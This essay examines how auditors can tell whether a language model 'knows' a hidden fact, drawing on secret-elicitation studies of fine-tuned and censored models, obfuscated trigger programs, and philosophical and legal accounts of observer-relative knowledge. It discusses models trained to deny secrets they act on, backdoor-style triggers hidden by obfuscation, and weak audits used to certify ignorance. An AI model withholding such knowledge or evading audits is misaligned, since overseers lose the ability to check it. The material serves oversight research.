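Secrets that researchers plant may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including six secret-word models. The researchers compared each model's internal states with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while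 an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that a model trained on only one subject overfits and learns to represent that subject all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the effect, and broad training for chat left little or no trace. Cywiński and colleagues had met the same problem in the first draft of the October paper, where white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word. They then retrained the secret-word and user-gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. They still caution that secrets that emerge over long training may be more spread out and harder to find.

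Experimenters can avoid this problem by studying knowledge they didn't plant. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions with over 1,500 reference facts and sampled ten answers to each question. Plain questions elicited 26% of the facts from the smaller of their two main models. Fine-tuning that model on general examples of honesty raised the figure to 73%. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Fine-tuning gives the elicitor yet another kind of access, the ability to change the weights before asking.

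Having the model write the user's message had worked best on the planted secrets, but here it produced less honest answers than plain questions did. No method removed all the false answers. But when the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another system had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could.

The reference facts in these experiments came from a different company's model, so the censored model may never have learned some of the 27% that the experiments failed to extract. It may also know them and withhold them. Researchers could check independently whether a model used its planted secret, but nobody has a similar test here to distinguish the two cases.

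## Is it a flaw that the verdict depends on the observer?

Under a cost-based definition, an auditor who has the key to the encrypted access codes can be right that the network knows them, while another auditor examining the same weights without the key can be right that it doesn't. Description cost avoids this disagreement, but it also counts the encrypted codes as known. A definition that reflects what people can find out has to include search cost, which depends on who is searching.

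### The case against observer-relative knowledge

We ordinarily think of knowledge as a state of the person who has it. Alice either knows her PIN or she doesn't, whether or not her questioner speaks her language. But under a definition that depends on the observer, the verdict can change while the network's weights stay the same. If the owner loses the key to the access codes, the network goes from knowing the codes to not knowing them, relative to that owner. A faster method of attack would reverse the verdict.

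Under a cost-based definition, a program that hides a secret better counts as knowing less. Suppose two programs compare every input with a secret trigger and misbehave when they find a match. One stores the trigger in plain form, and the other is an obfuscated copy from which no efficient procedure can recover the trigger without a key. Both behave the same way on every input, but by search cost only the plain one knows its trigger. That seems backwards to anyone worried about safety, since the obfuscated program acts on the same secret and is harder to catch.

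The definition is also open to abuse. A developer could specify an auditor who may only ask direct questions, then certify that the user-gender model doesn't know the user's gender. The certificate would be accurate, although an auditor who could write the start of a reply would get the gender from the same weights almost every time. Under the definition, one auditor's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, but whoever sets the terms of the audit can still choose a small budget and restrictive access.

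Removing the budget would give everyone the same verdict, but it would turn the definition back into containment, which counts nearly everything as knowledge.

### Can any object run any program?

Philosophers have had a similar debate about whether running a program is a fact about an object or about the person describing it. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a series of states. Suppose an automaton goes through states 1, 2, 1 and 3, and a rock's atoms go through four slightly different arrangements, a, b, c and d, over four seconds. If we let "state 1" mean "a or c", "state 2" mean b and "state 3" mean d, then the rock has run the automaton. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses Putnam's version to argue that computation is a description imposed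 from outside, so being able to interpret a system as running some program is no reason to call it conscious.

The parallel with hidden knowledge is close. If any sufficiently clever reading counts, we can read any fact out of any network.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a natural reply, that a real implementation must also match the runs that didn't happen. The labels for the rock cover only one history and don't settle what the rock would have done if the automaton had started in state 2. Putnam answered that someone who is free to define states however they like, including as long lists of alternatives, can match those other runs too.

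David Chalmers therefore asked for more structure. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, he describes a program's state as a list of components. To implement the program, an object must divide into corresponding parts that affect one another in the same pattern as the components. For a program with ten variables, the rock would need ten parts that influence one another in the right way, and relabelling the rock as a whole doesn't supply them.

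Interpretability researchers test whether a neural network implements an algorithm by choosing a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. They then copy part of an internal state from one run into another and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Passing this test is not enough if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights. The maps passed the test 100% of the time, although untrained models can't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

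This result also matters for use-based definitions, which require a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and improves performance. If any function of the internal state may count as a feature, however contrived, the requirement excludes very little. So use-based definitions also need a limit on complexity, and somebody has to choose it. The choice is probably not arbitrary, since Sutter and colleagues found that the maps a model needs become simpler as training proceeds. Geiger and colleagues would call even a contrived map an implementation, but they deny that it explains much. A good explanation predicts what a system will do on new inputs, and what makes it good depends partly on its users' goals and background knowledge.

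In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson approaches the puzzle by asking how much of the computation the observer does when interpreting a system. His example is a waterfall, which carries each possible initial state to a different final state. Someone can label the initial states with chess positions and the final states with good moves, and then say that the waterfall plays chess, but they have to work out the moves themselves to assign the labels.

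To get help from the waterfall, a player would need an efficient way to turn a position into an initial state and to read a good move from the final one. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, and that fact doesn't depend on the observer. Complexity theorists similarly require that translating one problem into another take less computing power than solving the original problem, because otherwise the translator could solve it directly. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers Putnam in a related way, by counting only outputs that are independent of one another, which relabelling a wall's states afterwards doesn't create.

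Access codes encrypted with a one-time pad are like Aaronson's waterfall, because the pad can supply all the content that the reader claims to find. A 128-bit key is far too short to do this. Limiting the reader therefore rules out contrived readings without specifying a particular observer. The requirement that an extraction procedure do markedly worse without the model is based on the same idea.

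But the limit doesn't exclude an ordinary ciphertext, because a short program can decode it, even though almost nobody can find that program. Aaronson's argument therefore helps to settle whether a network contains anything to read, but not who can read it.

### Properties that involve two things

Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so a claim about solubility has to name the solvent. Once it does, it is true or false regardless of who makes it. The same holds for a claim about a network, such as "a procedure with white-box access can extract these codes in 2⁴⁰ steps". It only looks subjective when the speaker leaves out the conditions.

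The verdicts of different observers are also consistent with one another. If access and prior information stay the same, a procedure that succeeds within one budget succeeds within every larger one. Each family of questions therefore has a minimum budget for extraction, which doesn't depend on the auditor's resources. The auditor's verdict depends on whether those resources reach the minimum.

This makes it less mysterious that the verdict can change while the network stays the same. A woman can become an aunt when her sibling has a child, without any change in her. But being an aunt is a poor model for knowledge, because knowledge is supposed to explain what the knower does. A driver turns back because she knows that the bridge is closed. Adding that a passer-by could have got this fact out of her in under a minute would not help explain why she turned back. The comparison with solubility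 shows that extractability is objective, but not that it is knowledge.

Philosophers have also proposed a relative account of information that does explain behaviour. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack whose neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. We would expect him to answer both questions if he believed that she lives there, and neither if he didn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's mind has to state which information he can use for which purpose, and they do this with an "access table".

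Such a table works well for the user-gender model, in the version that treats every user as a woman:

| Task | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Recommending a daily amount of iron | The user is a woman |
| Answering "What is my gender?" | Nothing relevant |
| Continuing a reply that someone has begun for it | Usually, the user is a woman |

Each row of an access table is a situation in which the agent has to act, so the table explains the agent's behaviour in a way that extractability can't. For the same reason, the table is of limited use to auditors. If an auditor writes the start of the model's reply, the model has to act in a new situation, which adds a row. Training a classifier on the model's internal states adds no row because it doesn't require the model to act.

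Access tables require judgment, because a table that divides situations too finely merely lists what the agent does and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief to a person only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally expect from someone who holds it. A belief does not count just because it appears in one row. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026 about chess players who overlook an easy checkmate, agrees that their problem is access rather than ignorance. He sees promise in models that divide the mind into fragments but calls them a "crude simplification".

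In computer science, *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) had already defined knowledge relative to the knower's own methods. It gives every agent some data and an algorithm. When asked whether the agent knows a statement, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that the agent can't work it out. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the algorithm returns "Yes". It has implicit knowledge if the statement holds in every situation compatible with its data and algorithm. Implicit knowledge is close to containment.

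In their example, an encrypted message reaches two agents, only one of whom has the key. Both implicitly know the message's content, but only the agent with the key knows it algorithmically. This difference comes from who has the key and doesn't depend on an outside observer.

This definition avoids the problem L-knowledge had with keys. Halpern and colleagues require the agent to have a suitable program as part of its own state, not just that such a program exists. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, a later paper by Halpern and Pucella, describes different eavesdroppers by giving them different algorithms. One can decipher messages only with keys it already has, while another can also try to guess keys.

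On this account, hiding a program's code does not reduce what the program knows, because the obfuscated program can still tell whether an input is its trigger. But the account fails on the problem that interests safety researchers most. A model trained to deny a secret answers "No" when asked about it, so if we treat its answers as the output of its algorithm, it has no algorithmic knowledge of the secret. We could instead treat an internal part of the network as the algorithm, but then we need a rule for choosing that part.

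### Choosing a standard observer

Another way to end the disagreement between auditors is to have everyone use the same observer, as cryptographers did with the knowledge extractor. A shared standard would stop developers from choosing a weak auditor, but it is hard to find an observer that gives sensible verdicts.

One candidate for the observer is any efficient procedure. But efficiency describes how running time grows with input size, and an audit concerns one network of a fixed size. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty for chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so a definition based only on growth can't explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't also know how to play perfectly. He replies that results about growth have usually been a good guide in practice. That defence is weaker when someone has deliberately chosen a large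 fixed number, such as the 2¹²⁸ possible keys of a cipher.

Even with the observer fixed, we must also choose which general question a case falls under. Aaronson asks whether a person knows that 432,150 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. It is hard for people to tell whether a large number is composite in general, but trivial if the number ends in 0. The person knows the answer only if they notice that the easy case applies.

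A second candidate is an observer who can use as much computation as it took to train the model. A company that could afford to train the network can perhaps afford to spend as much again on reading it. Suppose training took 10²⁶ operations, which is about 2⁸⁶. Even if testing a key took only one operation, this budget would be enough to test only about one in three trillion of the possible 128-bit keys. Anyone who wanted the verdict that the network is ignorant could therefore get it by making the key a few bits longer. There is also no general reason to expect that reading a network takes no more computation than training it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) considers a reporter that contains an obfuscated imitation of a human judge, and notes that removing the obfuscation can be far harder than learning to predict the judge from scratch.

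A third candidate bases the observer's budget on the computation being examined. A co-author of the 2021 report on latent knowledge proposed a condition called ascription universality in 2019. A questioner receives a computation as a hint, along with slightly more resources than the computation uses. The questioner is universal if, for every computation, its answers are at least as well informed as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. For example, someone might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Roughly, an ascription is reasonable if making it doesn't involve doing the hard work that the computation is supposed to have done. Aaronson sets the same requirement for someone who reads chess moves from a waterfall.

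"Well informed" needs a definition, and the proposal gives one from the point of view of a judge. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the questioner's and E₂ those ascribed to the computation. The questioner dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[ X | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ].

The judge keeps trusting the questioner, whatever the judge learns about the questioner's beliefs and the computation's. If the questioner gives a theft an 80% chance and the computation gives it 30%, a judge who hears both figures should settle on 80%.

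Here too, the verdict depends on an observer, in this case the judge. The questioner has to know everything the judge knows, and one commenter pointed out that this is impossible if the judge has just thought of a random number. The proposal's author accepted this, called the dependence on a judge an artifact of the approach, and hoped that a better definition would remove it. That would probably require a theory of justified belief, which the author didn't have. The proposal also doesn't resolve its hardest cases. Its author was fairly hopeful about computations that reason in recognisable steps, but much more worried about opaque ones that simply work.

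European data protection law also has to specify an observer. It covers information about identifiable people, and a person counts as identifiable if there is a means of identifying them that anyone is reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list linking codes to names. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that such data can stop being personal data for the recipient, as Wery (2025) reports in *Pseudonymisation*. But the agency still had the list, and it had a duty to tell people who would receive their comments. The Court assessed that duty from the agency's position, then sent the case back to the lower court. The same comments can therefore be personal data for one holder and not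 for another, and the relevant observer depends on whose duty is in question.

### Should elicitation cover obfuscated knowledge?

A standard observer will be unable to reach some facts, which raises the question of whether overseers should expect to get them. This question came up in an online exchange about the 2021 report, where one commenter suggested having two AI systems argue before a human judge for and against each plan for guarding the diamond. A known weakness of such debates is that one side may rely on an obfuscated argument, which here means reasoning too large for the judge to check, not a scrambled program. The commenter thought this might not matter, because the facts in the report's examples seemed simple. Anyone who learned that a thief had taken the diamond would reject the plan.

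Those on the report's side replied that elicitation does have to cover obfuscated knowledge. The predictor may work well for no reason that anybody can state. To convince a judge that the diamond is safe, a debater would then have to show that the predictor's whole picture of the world is good, and there may be no manageable argument for that. The judge might need only a small piece of an enormous computation to decide, but there may be no short proof that it is the right piece, and other pieces could lead to a different decision.

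The exchange ended on a more modest standard, in which the person asks about particular pieces of manageable size and the model reports what those pieces were "instead of inventing something else". On this view, which concerns the model's honesty more than the person's ability to check, elicitation should deliver facts that the person can't verify, provided the person knows how to ask for them. The standard fits the vault well, but it doesn't settle the cryptographic cases, because an obfuscated program can use a secret without holding it in a form that anybody could ask about.

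### Separate reports in place of a verdict

Auditors could also replace the single verdict with three findings about each fact: whether the weights determine it, whether the model's computation uses it, and what access, compute and prior information are enough to extract it.

For the two programs with a trigger, the reports on containment and use would be identical and only the report on extraction would differ, so nobody would have to say that the obfuscated program knows less. Nobody would have to decide whether an honestly trained network "really" knows colliding pairs that nobody can find, either. A developer who had tested a model only with direct questions would have to say so in the report on extraction, and readers could judge how little those tests rule out.

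In practice, this means that auditors may be unable to find out whether an obfuscated model uses a fact, and they would have to leave that report blank. But the answer would not change with the observer, because once we fix how complicated a feature may be, the model either uses the fact or doesn't, even if nobody can find out which.

A more serious complaint is that people sometimes need a verdict. Christiano and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a reporter had withheld something and was not merely ignorant. The report on use mostly meets this need, because a model that acts on a fact while denying it is withholding the fact, however hard the fact is to find in its weights. Someone deciding whether an audit can rule out a backdoor needs the report on extraction instead, and it doesn't help them to know that an observer with unlimited time would succeed. The word "knows" does harm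 mainly when people mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other, as when a developer presents a failed extraction as evidence that a model has nothing to hide.

### A password that its owner cannot state

The same questions arise for people. Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, taught people a password that they could use but couldn't reveal, even under threat. The method relies on implicit learning, which is picking up a pattern without being aware of it. Trainees play a computer game for about 45 minutes, pressing one of six keys as each falling circle reaches the bottom of the screen. Most of the circles follow a repeating secret sequence of 30 key presses. To log in, trainees play again with the secret sequence mixed among unfamiliar ones, and the system checks whether they do better on the one they practised.

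Each secret sequence has 6 × 5 = 30 presses because every ordered pair of different keys occurs exactly once. There are about 248 billion such sequences, so the password has roughly 38 bits of entropy. Bojinov and colleagues tested people recruited online and found that they could still log in at later sessions but could not reconstruct the sequence or even recognise short fragments of it.

An interrogator who demands the password is an elicitor limited to direct questions, and gets nothing. One who already has a candidate sequence can test it by putting it into the game and watching how well the prisoner plays. At five minutes per test, trying all 248 billion candidates would take more than two million years. A computer that could check a billion guesses a second would need only about four minutes, so the prisoner's slowness protects the password far more than its length does. The result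 about fragments matters because there are only 150 possible fragments of three presses. If people could pick out the familiar ones, an interrogator could piece the sequence together in an afternoon.

Standard observers work badly in this case. An interrogator given only as much time as the training took would have 45 minutes, enough for nine guesses, and would conclude that the prisoner doesn't know the password. Algorithmic knowledge works no better if we go by what people say, because the prisoner can only answer "?" when asked whether a given sequence is the right one. Yet the prisoner can log in the next morning, which they couldn't do if they had retained nothing of the sequence.

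An access table can easily record that the sequence is available for playing the game but not for stating or recognising it. Elga and Rayo discuss several similar cases. A patient with brain damage can't report the angle of a slot, or hold a card at the same angle, but turns the card correctly when asked to post it through the slot. A competent cyclist begins a right turn by steering briefly to the left but, when asked to explain how to turn, usually says the opposite.

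We can also report separately what is stored, what is used, and who can extract it. The prisoner's brain contains the sequence and uses it during the game, but only someone with a short list of candidates can extract it. If engineers built a scanner that could read such sequences directly from the brain, anyone who relied on the scheme to resist coercion would have to replace it the day the scanner was switched on. But it would be strange to say that everyone who had taken the training began to know their password that day.
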